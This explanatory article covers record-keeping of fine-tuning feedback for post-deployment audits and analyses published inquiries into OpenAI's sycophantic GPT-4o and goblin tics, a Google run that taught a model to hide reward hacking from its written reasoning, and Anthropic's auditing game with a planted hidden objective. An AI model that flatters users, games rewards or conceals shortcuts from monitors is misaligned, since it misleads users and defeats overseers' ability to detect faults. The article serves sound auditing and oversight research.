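# Keeping records of fine-tuning feedback for audits after deployment

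## What feedback records fine-tuning produces

A developer first pretrains a large language model to predict text, using a huge body of writing. The pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning turns it into a usable product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, by shaping its behaviour with feedback. This feedback consists of example answers, people's ratings and corrections, choices between rival answers, and scores from automated checks. The developer can store each judgment, along with the context needed to interpret it, as a feedback record.

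These records matter most when something goes wrong after release. A retrospective audit examines, after release, how the developer trained a model and why the model behaves as it does. OpenAI ran one on itself in 2025, after a ChatGPT update turned out to flatter users. An auditor can only work with the records that the developer made and kept. It is unclear how much developers should keep, because the records contain users' private messages and paid workers' judgments, cost money to maintain, and reveal methods that companies would rather keep private.

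### What each stage leaves behind

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model further on examples of good answers. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, this teaches the model to produce answers "in the right shape". The record is a prompt and an answer, with a note of who or what wrote the answer. The writer is often another model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists about 2.27 million such examples for the smaller version of its reasoning model, many with reasoning generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The developers removed examples with incomplete reasoning, unclear licences, heavy repetition or mentions of other AI companies. A list of those removals would also be a feedback record, since each removal is a judgment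 on an output.

The developer then collects preference comparisons. The partly trained model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person paid to write, rate, rank or correct model outputs) says which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training on it, which removes the distinction between "slightly better" and "far better". Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer was only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may have been wrong. A bad answer marked "chosen" therefore does not show that anyone approved of it.

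Some comparisons are made without a judge. For the 200,000 preference pairs used to train its reasoning model, the *Olmo 3* team took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Without the names of the two models, an auditor can't tell why one answer was marked as preferred.

The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives outputs a numerical score predicting which ones people will prefer. The records from this stage are the reward model, the list of comparisons used to train it, and the training settings.

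Reinforcement learning puts the number to work. The model in training writes outputs, or rollouts, a reward signal scores each one, and the training process makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert gives the usual goal as maximising

average of r(x, y) − β × D(new model, starting model)

where r is the score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. With a small β, the same scores can change the model a good deal more. An auditor who has every score and no β cannot tell how hard the scores pushed. (Some developers, the *Olmo 3* team among them, drop the drift term altogether, and an auditor would need to know that as well.)

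A single score doesn't show whether training made an answer more or less likely. In the method *Olmo 3* describes, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training uses each answer's score minus the group's average. A score of 0.7 makes an answer less likely if the group's average is 0.9 and more likely if it is 0.3, so an auditor needs the group's other scores to interpret a stored score. When every answer in a group scores the same, the system discards the group because it provides no training signal.

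Developers repeat this sequence many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating the comparisons, the safety policies and the reward models. Developers also skip stages. *What Broke & Why* reports that work on agents and on tasks with checkable answers often omits preference comparisons. A program then scores the output, for instance by running tests on the model's code, and the record consists of the rollout, the tests and the result. Lambert describes a further stage in recent recipes, in which developers train a set of specialist models and then use them all to teach one final model. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. A judgment may have shaped a specialist that was never released to users, so tracing a fault in the released model means first working out which specialist it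 came from.

### Scores given by other models

When no program can check an answer, developers often have another model grade it. For open-ended chat, *Olmo 3* used Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, to score each answer between 0 and 1. The technical report usefully names the grader and prints its prompts.

A score can be ambiguous without the prompt that produced it. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of AI graders that change over time, quotes two versions of a grading prompt. Both ask for a whole number from 0 to 4, but the second also tells the grader to be strict, to reserve 4 for flawless work and to pick the lower score when unsure between two. A stored 3 could mean a flawed answer under the first version and a very good one under the second, and an auditor can't tell from the score alone which version was used.

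The grader's exact version also matters, because vendors can repoint some model names to a newer model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay grading, notes this problem, and one of its graders stopped accepting requests partway through the study after the provider classed it as a legacy model. Developers can archive the grader along with the scores if its weights are downloadable. If they can only rent access to it over the internet, they should record everything else.

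Converting old scores to a newer grader's scale does not reliably work either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had neighbouring versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 changed 59% of the top 30%, and the newer version gave 93% of the proposals an identical score. An auditor can correct for a shift that moves every score by the same amount, but no formula can reproduce a changed order from the old scores, because two proposals with the same old score can get different new ones. The collapse into identical scores was also specific to the task, as the newer Mistral version could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones. It is therefore hard to tell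 from a grader's name alone whether its old scores are still meaningful.

A developer who keeps the grader and the prompt but not the scores may get different scores when rerunning them for an audit. Yorke (2026) tested roughly this in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, using a fixed set of 500 coding and mathematics prompts and two models' answers to them. Yorke pinned the grader to one version of GPT-4.1, set its randomness to zero and ran the same setup three times. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts switched between win, tie and loss. Close calls switched most often, with 43.4% of ties changing on a rerun, compared with only about 5% of verdicts at the two widest margins. Setups that asked for a verdict without reasoning first were much steadier, at 2.0% to 7.0%. A rerun would therefore recover most clear verdicts but change many of the close ones. The study covered one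 grader and two kinds of task, and others may do better or worse. Still, the original score takes up only a few bytes, so there seems to be no good reason to discard it.

### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

In a hypothetical case, a tenant asks a chatbot on 3 March whether it is all right to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. The chatbot's six-paragraph answer warns that withholding rent can lead to eviction and recommends an advice service. The tenant clicks thumbs-down and leaves no comment.

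The developer's software removes the tenant's name and adds the question to a pool for annotators. On 20 March the current model, version 5.2, writes two answers. Answer A is long and includes the eviction warning, while B is short and leaves it out. Annotator 0417, following version 7 of the instructions, which call for direct answers, marks B as slightly better, a 5 on the eight-point scale. A script turns the 5 into a win for B. The pair passes a quality filter, and housing questions count twice in the training mix. The developer trains a reward model, RM-12, on this pair and 400,000 others, then uses RM-12 to score rollouts in a reinforcement learning run, R-88. The run produces version 5.3, which the developer releases in June. By August, housing advisers have noticed that the chatbot no longer mentions eviction.

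A single comparison out of 400,000 did not cause the behavior being audited. The auditor wants to know whether a few thousand similar ones did, and each field in the record helps the auditor answer a different part of that question.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The rent question and any earlier messages | What sort of request taught the model this habit? |
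| Answers, and the model that wrote them | A (long) and B (short), both from version 5.2 | What did the winning answer have that the loser lacked? |
| Judgment, in its original form | 5 out of 8 | Did the annotator dislike the long answer or barely prefer the short one? |
| Time | 20 March | Did the judgment come before or after a change in policy or software? |
| Coded annotator identity | 0417 | Do the odd choices come from a handful of people or from everyone? |
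| Version of the instructions | 7 | Did the annotator break the rules or follow them? |
| Filtering and weighting | Kept; counted twice | Did the judgment reach training, and with how much force? |
| Training run | RM-12, then R-88, with settings | By what route did the judgment influence the model? |
| Resulting model version | 5.3 | Does any of this concern the model people are complaining about? |

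If the grader is an AI, the record gives the grader's version instead of an annotator's code, and the grading prompt instead of the annotator's instructions. Using annotator codes is a form of pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes that someone with separate information can still link to a person. These codes carry privacy risks of their own.

In this case the instructions would probably be the most revealing entry. If version 7 asks for direct answers and doesn't mention warnings, annotator 0417 did the job properly and the fault lies with whoever wrote version 7. Without the instructions field, the same data would make the annotators look careless.

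An auditor without records of how feedback was filtered and weighted can go badly wrong, because the data a company collected may not be the data it trained on. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described training recipe, drew on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference comparisons. Its reinforcement learning used the collection's prompts but not the human choices. An off-the-shelf reward model supplied the scores, with a penalty for excessive length. Anyone who saw the dataset's name on a list of sources might reasonably have blamed its annotators for the model's habits. Companies also discard data they have bought. In Lambert's account of buying comparisons from vendors, teams throw away a larger share of early batches than of later ones for poor quality, and data worth millions of dollars probably never reaches a final model.

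Weighting also applies to whole reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. One of those signals has been thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. No annotator reviews these clicks before they are used in training, so the tenant's thumbs-down would have counted directly, whether it meant that the answer was too long, wrong or simply unwelcome.

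For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the entry for the training run also has to cover the software. For example, in *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing and training such agents, each trial has a manifest that identifies the exact versions of the source code and the packaged software environment and includes digital fingerprints of the starting data. The trial also exports a log of events and the final score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a permanent log of every command and its result in each sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which an agent practises. The engineers use the log to resume interrupted runs, trace what caused each change and replay old sessions. An auditor could also use it to trace changes and replay sessions, but the company decides separately how long to keep it.

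### Records, summaries and documentation

The rows in the table are raw records. A summary counts or averages them, such as "annotators preferred the shorter answer in 61% of housing questions". Documentation is a written description of the data or the training, such as a paragraph explaining that paid annotators compared answers for helpfulness. Companies can publish documentation far more readily than raw records because it doesn't contain anyone's messages, so it is tempting to treat documentation as a substitute for the records.

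An auditor who has only the overall scores can miss inconsistent grading. In Yorke's experiment, the overall score moved by only about a point between runs because the changes on individual prompts mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that switched between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

A different weakness of documentation is that it covers only the questions its writers thought of. OpenAI reports in its paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, that it used 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. Lambert notes that the paper does not document whether those prompts had already been used in an earlier stage. An auditor with the raw lists of prompts could check this by comparing them.

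Raw records have gaps as well. In the invented case, the 400,000 comparisons don't show why somebody decided that version 7 should ask for direct answers. That reason, if it survives, is in a memo or a meeting note. An auditor needs the documentation to learn what the developer intended and the records to check whether it happened. Together, they give the provenance of a piece of data, which is its documented history from its origin through each change to its use in training.

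Training records also differ from logs of the deployed model's use. A usage log would show what the tenant typed on 3 March and what the chatbot replied. Similar logs from August could establish that the eviction warning had disappeared, but not why, because they do not show what the developer did with the conversation in between. A single click can appear in both kinds of record. OpenAI describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals to compare a candidate model with the current one in small trials before launch, and it also fed such clicks into training as a reward signal. Unless the record marks how the developer used a click, an auditor cannot tell whether it was used to evaluate the model or to train it. Developers may also delete the two kinds of data on different schedules, so a training record can outlast the conversation that would explain it, or the conversation can outlast the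 training record.

### What storage costs

Bulk is the obvious objection to keeping all this. A rough estimate, for illustration only, suggests that for text it is a weak one.

If one comparison, with its prompt, two answers and other fields, takes 10 kilobytes, one million comparisons take 10 gigabytes. Rollouts take more space. If each has 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token takes 4 bytes, 100 million rollouts take 8 terabytes. *Olmo 3* reports an average of more than 10,000 tokens and a ceiling of about 32,000, so 20,000 is a fairly generous assumption for a reasoning model.

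Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per hour, or about two cents a month. At that price, storing the million comparisons would cost about 19 cents a month, and storing the 100 million rollouts about $149. By comparison, Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Archive storage would cut the cost of storing the rollouts to about $9 a month, but it has a minimum charge of a year and a fee for reading the data back. Retrieving all 8 terabytes once would cost about $370, more than the price of three years of archive storage.

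The estimate covers little beyond the text of the rollouts. Some training methods also use the probability that the model gave to each token, and the *Olmo 3* method uses two such probabilities per token, one from the software that writes the rollouts and one from the software that trains on them. Storing both at 4 bytes each would triple the total to 24 terabytes, which would cost roughly $450 a month. The *DeepSeek-V4* team already separates the small descriptive data about each rollout from the much larger token-by-token fields, for speed. A company could use the same split to keep the descriptive data for years and the token-by-token fields for a few months.

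For agent tasks, the record also includes the software environments. They aren't feedback, but an auditor who wants to rerun a test from two years ago needs the environment as it was then. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the storage used by several collections of programming tasks. SWE-Gym stores a separate packaged environment for each of its 2,400 tasks and needs 6 terabytes, three quarters of the space of the 100 million rollouts above. SWE-smith shares environments between tasks and needs only 295 gigabytes for 50,000 tasks.

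Making the records searchable costs extra. AWS's *Amazon S3* price list includes a service that stores data in tables ready for analysis for $0.0265 per gigabyte per month. At that rate, storing the 8 terabytes would cost roughly $200 a month, before charges for requests and upkeep. Somebody also has to link the tables so that a search starting from model version 5.3 can find annotator 0417. Building these links is much easier during training than after a complaint.

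The storage bill also leaves out the cost of security and redaction. Removing the tenant's name from an account field is simple, but removing it from a message, along with the street, the landlord and the medical reason the heating matters, takes software that makes mistakes and people to check it. Redaction can also damage the evidence. If too much of the message is cut, the auditor can no longer see why one answer was better. For as long as the company keeps the remaining data, it needs access controls, encryption and a log of who has looked at the data.

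## Tracing model behaviour back to training rewards at OpenAI and Google

Whether these records are worth keeping depends partly on whether they help explain a model's behaviour. Three published inquiries give some evidence. OpenAI investigated why GPT-4o flattered users and, later, why several GPT-5 models mentioned goblins so often. Google examined a training run that had taught a model not to disclose its cheating. Both companies investigated their own models and published mostly findings, so readers often have to infer from the analysis which records must have existed.

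### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, behaviour known as sycophancy. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

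To roll back the update, OpenAI needed only a stored copy of the earlier model, not a diagnosis. It published a diagnosis on 2 May, which it called an "early assessment". The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested them separately. They included better use of user feedback, memory (details that ChatGPT carries over from one conversation to another) and fresher data. To use the feedback, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

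OpenAI doesn't explain how the primary signal lost influence. Dilution is the simplest possibility, and a little arithmetic shows how it could work. Take a set of prompts, each with some flattering answers and some plain ones. For each reward signal, the gap is the average score of the flattering answers minus the average score of the plain ones. Then, roughly,

push towards flattery = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + …

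where each w is the weight that the developer gives to a signal. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.10 lower than plain ones, and the signal built from clicks scores them 0.30 higher. With the primary signal alone, the push is −0.10 and training makes flattery rarer. If the clicks then take 30% of the weight, the push becomes 0.7 × (−0.10) + 0.3 × 0.30 = +0.02, and flattery grows, although the primary signal still marks it down exactly as much as before. In this invented case the turning point comes when the clicks carry a quarter of the weight. A developer who had tried them at 20% would have seen no problem.

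With the stored rollouts, each signal's separate score for them, and the weights, an investigator could replace the invented numbers with real ones. OpenAI gives no figure for any signal's contribution and doesn't say that it went back to the rollouts. To write its explanation, it clearly needed a list of the changes in the update and the results of the tests before release. Readers can only infer whether it used other records, and its wording ("we believe", "likely") suggests that the explanation was itself partly inference.

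Methods for estimating how much each reward contributes to a behaviour are still new. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its authors, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, observe that most discussion of how such traits spread is qualitative. The published explanation of GPT-4o's flattery is also qualitative. It may well be right, but it doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

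Part of the cause may also lie outside the rewards. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it in general. To find out, someone would have to ask the model the same questions with memory on and off, because reward scores and weights would not show the effect of memory.

The most direct test of the whole explanation would be to train the update again with one change left out. Testing every combination would soon take too many training runs, since three changes can combine in eight ways and ten in 1,024, and OpenAI mentions that there were others besides the three it names. Another test might have required less training. Since OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, it must have had trial models that contained only one of them. It doesn't say whether it kept those models, but if it did, it could have gone back and measured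 flattery in each, which nobody had thought to do the first time. This would have caught a change that produced flattery by itself, but it could have missed one that did harm only in combination with others, which is what OpenAI suspects happened.

The tests before release missed the problem because none was designed to detect it. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm done by malicious users. Its researchers were studying related matters such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. In an A/B test, a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the new model.

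That last result was weaker evidence than it looked. The trial counted side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but also the same kind of click that the update had used as a reward signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI says, more mildly, that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show flattery in enough detail. An auditor would want to compare the reward weights with the test measures, because the overlap is easy to miss with only one of the two lists.

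Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. The company gave more weight to user metrics than to the testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision. For a retrospective audit, the testers' remarks are probably the best pre-release evidence of a problem. If anyone wrote them down, they count as feedback records, even though no training run used them. A company that archives only its training data would lose them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it has the remarks in writing or was relying on people's memories.

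Anyone who used ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, but outsiders couldn't test OpenAI's explanation for it because the company published no weights, scored answers or A/B test figures. OpenAI conceded that it had given too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. After the rollback, ChatGPT users could no longer prompt the faulty version.

### The goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

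A year later, OpenAI published a far more detailed investigation of a much less serious fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI didn't pursue them for some months.

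There was a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", which explained some of the whimsy. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across the product.

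OpenAI doesn't discuss whether users' interests could explain these figures. People who choose the Nerdy personality may well ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are a relevant topic. Conversation logs alone can't easily separate the effect of users' interests from the model's own tendencies.

OpenAI then turned to its training records. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. Both sets of outputs answered the same request, so customers' interests could not explain a difference in score. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs containing either word higher than those without.

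OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that can yield 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If creatures had no effect on the signal, and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for a single signal. It would be much weaker if OpenAI had checked 50 signals and reported the one that stood out, since there would be a roughly even chance of at least one such fluke among 50 signals that creatures didn't affect. But OpenAI already suspected its personality training before it looked, which makes a fluke less likely. More datasets with the same percentage would make it less likely still.

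It is also not quite clear whether the signal rewarded the creatures themselves or the playful tone that came with them. OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But the signal was meant to reward playfulness, and an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful than one that doesn't, so it may have scored well even without the goblin. Someone could test this by changing "a little goblin in the wiring" to "a little fault in the wiring" in a stored output, leaving everything else the same, and scoring both versions. That would require the original scoring system in working order, as well as the outputs. OpenAI describes no such test. The distinction matters because a reward for playfulness in general would encourage other playful habits even after the goblins had gone.

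The Nerdy reward explained why the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins so often, but not why a third of mentions came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started lower. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, so it took the parallel rise as a sign that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

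Transfer is the natural explanation for the two curves, but a second cause acting in both settings would produce the same pattern. A model trained identically but without the Nerdy reward would help to decide between them, and OpenAI doesn't report training one. OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which could be the second cause. Further searching turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The variety of creatures fits the idea that the original reward favoured a style of writing more than any particular word.

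OpenAI inferred a feedback loop from these findings. Suppose a user of the Nerdy personality asks why a tap drips, and the model in training writes two correct answers, one of which blames a goblin in the washer. The reward for playfulness scores that answer higher, so the model becomes slightly more likely to mention goblins in later rollouts. The developer then uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. If an example is included without its Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers about plumbing. It then starts the next round of reinforcement learning mentioning goblins more often than before, so more of its answers earn the higher reward.

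The step in that chain with the weakest support is the one from rollouts to fine-tuning examples. OpenAI states that model-generated rollouts go into supervised fine-tuning and that later training can spread a rewarded tic, but it doesn't report tracing any particular mention of goblins from a Nerdy rollout into the data for GPT-5.5. A text search can find every such mention in a dataset, but not who or what wrote it. To confirm the loop, OpenAI would have needed each example's provenance, including the model that produced it, the prompt and the score. The loop is plausible and fits the evidence, and someone with provenance records could count the examples that passed through it.

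| Step in the inquiry | Record it needed | Stated or inferred | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the words before and after GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT answers, or word counts, from both periods | The counts are stated; the stored text is inferred | Whether each use was a metaphor or a relevant mention |
| Compare Nerdy with the rest of ChatGPT | The personality setting attached to each answer | Stated | Whether Nerdy users asked about fantasy more often |
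| Compare outputs from the same task | Rollouts grouped by task, with a separate score from each reward signal | The outputs are stated; the stored scores are inferred | The number of datasets and the size of the difference |
| Track mentions during training | Outputs from successive points in training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | The outputs are stated; how OpenAI kept them is inferred | The outputs behind the two trends |
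| Search the GPT-5.5 fine-tuning data | The text of the examples | Stated | The number of matches and which model wrote them |

On the third step, OpenAI might have rescored the old outputs instead of looking up their original scores. That could be good enough for finding a broad tendency across many outputs, but it would be risky for any single pair, because Yorke's fixed grader often gave different verdicts on the same close calls.

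GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions, and employees noticed them as soon as they tried the new model in Codex. OpenAI had already retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never shipped with it, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that bans goblins, pigeons and all other creatures from conversation "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. In training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing the creature words.

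OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o fault by going back a version, because a single update had introduced it. The goblin problem had built up over several generations of models, and by the time anyone took it seriously, there was no recent version without it that OpenAI could sensibly restore. This made diagnosis, and the records it relied on, more valuable than in the GPT-4o case.

Missing records don't seem to have caused the delay. OpenAI saw the first sign in November but didn't pursue it, because a few extra goblins looked harmless. The delay does affect how long a company should keep its rollouts. About four months passed between the launch of GPT-5.1 and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. A developer that deleted rollouts after 90 days could still have compared outputs from GPT-5.4's training, but would have lost those from GPT-5.1, where the trouble apparently began. OpenAI doesn't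 say which model's outputs it used in its comparison.

The first two steps were the most sensitive part of the inquiry because they drew on real people's conversations, but they might not have needed the text itself. A company could keep a daily count of every word its chatbot uses, broken down by personality, and delete the conversations. With 100,000 words, ten personalities and 8 bytes per count, the records would take up about 3 gigabytes a year. Someone worried about goblins in March could then look up how often the chatbot had mentioned them in November, even if nobody was watching for them at the time. The company would have to drop rare words, since some would be people's names. Counts would also lose the context, so they could not have shown that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This seems a fair trade for tracking a verbal tic, but counts would be useless for detecting flattery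 because no particular word identifies it.

OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could confirm that the model starts mentioning the creatures again. This doesn't test OpenAI's explanation for the behaviour. Press coverage doesn't provide an independent check either, since The Decoder cites OpenAI as its source.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

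In the goblin case, searching for the offending words revealed the problem. Google's case shows that the same technique can be badly misleading when training has put pressure on the words themselves.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend, for example by altering a test so that broken code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

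In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for the hacking terms would have concluded that cheating had more than halved. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

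The figures look worse combined than they do separately. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training, and the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, silent shortcuts would go from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many. This is only an approximation, because it treats the 26% rise as a rise in the shortcuts themselves. Shortcuts that the model admitted to would go from 888 to about 801, a fall of only a tenth, compared with the 61% fall in the count of words. The two measures evidently pick up different things, and the model may have kept alluding to many of its shortcuts in blander language. An auditor who had kept the count of words but discarded the reasoning could not check this.

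The model might have mentioned hacking less often during the first run for some other reason, for instance because models grow terser as they train. Google compared it with a similar run, done after engineers had hidden the model's thoughts, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout. Google treats this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, and the argument is reasonable. OpenAI's goblin inquiry had no comparison run without the suspected pressure. However, Google compared only two runs, and the first was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to a full-sized one.

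It is harder to establish how Google discovered the mistake. The passage that Cheng quotes starts with the error already known and describes an attempt to estimate its effect. Engineers might have found the error by reading the code that assembles the reward, or they might have noticed the model writing out less of its reasoning and worked backwards. The comparison run shows that they did, at some point, identify what the penalty had access to and remove that access. We can infer that they had a record of which parts of each rollout went to the scoring system, either in a settings file or in the version of the code used at the time, because they would have needed one to do this after the event.

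The other records are easier to infer with confidence. Google says it analysed an existing training run. To compare the beginning of that run with the end, it needed rollouts from both points, or saved copies of the model from both that could generate new ones. It needed the reasoning and the solution from each rollout, because a silent shortcut is one that appears in the solution but not in the reasoning. It also needed a way to recognise a shortcut from the solution alone, and the findings depend on that method. If it missed some shortcuts, or overlooked a veiled admission in the reasoning, the shares of 11.2% and 36.4% would both be off, the later one perhaps by more, since this sort of pressure on a model could make its reasoning vaguer.

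Outsiders are less able to check Google's account than either of OpenAI's. Users had noticed the flattery and the goblins and complained about both before OpenAI explained them. The fault Google reported occurred in a run that never became a product, so no user could have encountered it, and the public knows of it only because Google chose to report it. Without the rollouts and the method for spotting shortcuts, nobody else can repeat the count.

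Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode also shows why auditors need a record of what each reward signal was given to score. How far they can rely on written reasoning as the model's own account of how it reached an answer depends on whether a reward signal ever had access to that reasoning during training. Auditors can find this out only from the record, not from the reasoning itself.

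## A blind test of auditors with and without training data

Nobody could check the answers that OpenAI and Google gave about their own models, because nobody knew the true causes beforehand. Researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports that the three teams with access to the training data found the fault, and the one team without it did not. This is probably the most direct evidence that training data helps auditors, but it is weaker evidence for keeping feedback records than it looks.

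### The planted fault

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on AI-written documents that reported the errors as fact. The documents imitated paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and traced the errors to a fictional Oxford study. Next, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also began exploiting the other five, although fine-tuning had included no examples of them. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the model had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

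The four teams knew none of this. They had about a day to look for anything worrying, and were then due to spend up to two more days (one day for the team without data) on one odd habit, the model's tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself. This habit was one of the five that fine-tuning had left out. To pass, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

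Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and three collections of data. The first held 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. About 450 of these, or 0.01%, were planted, and the rest were a random sample of Anthropic's real pretraining data. Someone reading sequences at random, at ten seconds each, would take about 28 hours on average to find a planted one. The second collection held about 70,000 prompts and answers from supervised fine-tuning, in which the answers exploited the 47 errors wherever possible. The third held about 10,000 prompts and answers from reinforcement learning, drawn from the top-scoring quarter.

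| Team | Access | Method | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Inspected the model's internal activity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Catalogued odd behaviours, then inspected internal activity | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Coaxed keywords out of the model, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Questioned the model; failed | More than 14 | More than 70 |

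The hours run until a team discovered that the model had absorbed the invented errors. After that, listing them was easy.

### From a search to the answer

Team 1 was a single researcher using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the training text that activates it most. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that became active. One of them responded to the planted documents about reward-model errors.

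The fastest team needed the training data but could have done without the autoencoder. The researchers later tried a plain semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the same sentence as the query, a planted document came up 20th. The search used a small, unrelated model and did not use the one under investigation.

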